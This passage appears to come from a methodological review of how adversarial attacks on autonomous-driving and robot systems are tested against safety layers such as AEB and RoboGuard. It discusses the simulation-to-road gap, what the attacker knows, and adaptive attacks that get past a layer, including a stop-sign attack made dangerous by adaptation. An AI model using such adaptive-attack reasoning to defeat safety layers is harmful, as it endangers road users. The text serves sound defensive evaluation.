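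None of these transfer tests included a safety layer, so they don't show how well a layer's protection would carry over to a real car. That also depends on the car's brakes and steering. If real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than simulated ones, a car at 50 mph travels another 4.5 metres before it slows down. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compares software simulation, two intermediate setups and real driving on the same small vehicle, and examines perception, control and overall behaviour separately. An attack study with the same design could show whether the car's sensors or its brakes caused a layer that worked in simulation to fail on the road.

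### What the attacker knows about the safety layer

If a test uses an attack designed for the model alone, the harm measured with the safety layer active is a lower bound, apart from sampling error, on the harm that an attacker who knows about the layer could cause. That attacker could use the same attack or choose one that does more harm with the layer active.

More runs can't make up for a poorly chosen attack, because a confidence interval covers only chance differences between runs of the same attack. For example, 10,000 runs with an attack that ignores the safety layer would give a very precise success rate for that attack, but they wouldn't show how often an attack designed to get past the layer would succeed.

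A study's attack may also not use everything the study assumes the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker may know every detail of the driver-assistance software, from public code or from taking apart a car of the same model. But they took the sizes of the errors in their attack from earlier research and didn't adapt them to each safety layer. They saw no accidents in 120 runs, which is good evidence about those errors but weak evidence about an attacker who had planned for AEB. Studies should state what the attacker knows about the layer's rules, thresholds and sensors, and whether the attack uses that knowledge.

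Researchers can also test the safety layer without designing an attack. Wong and colleagues did this by forcing the model's aim angle to a constant left turn. Repeating the test with errors of many sizes, directions and durations would show which errors the layer stops, however an attacker might produce them. The result would hold only for the errors tested, and only if the attacker can't alter the layer's own inputs.

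If an attack adapted to the safety layer fails, the value of that result depends on how hard the researchers tried, so they should report the number of attempts and the information they used. The effect of adapting an attack varies too much for a standard correction. Adaptation added only about 3 percentage points to the success rate against RoboGuard, but it made the previously harmless stop-sign attack dangerous.
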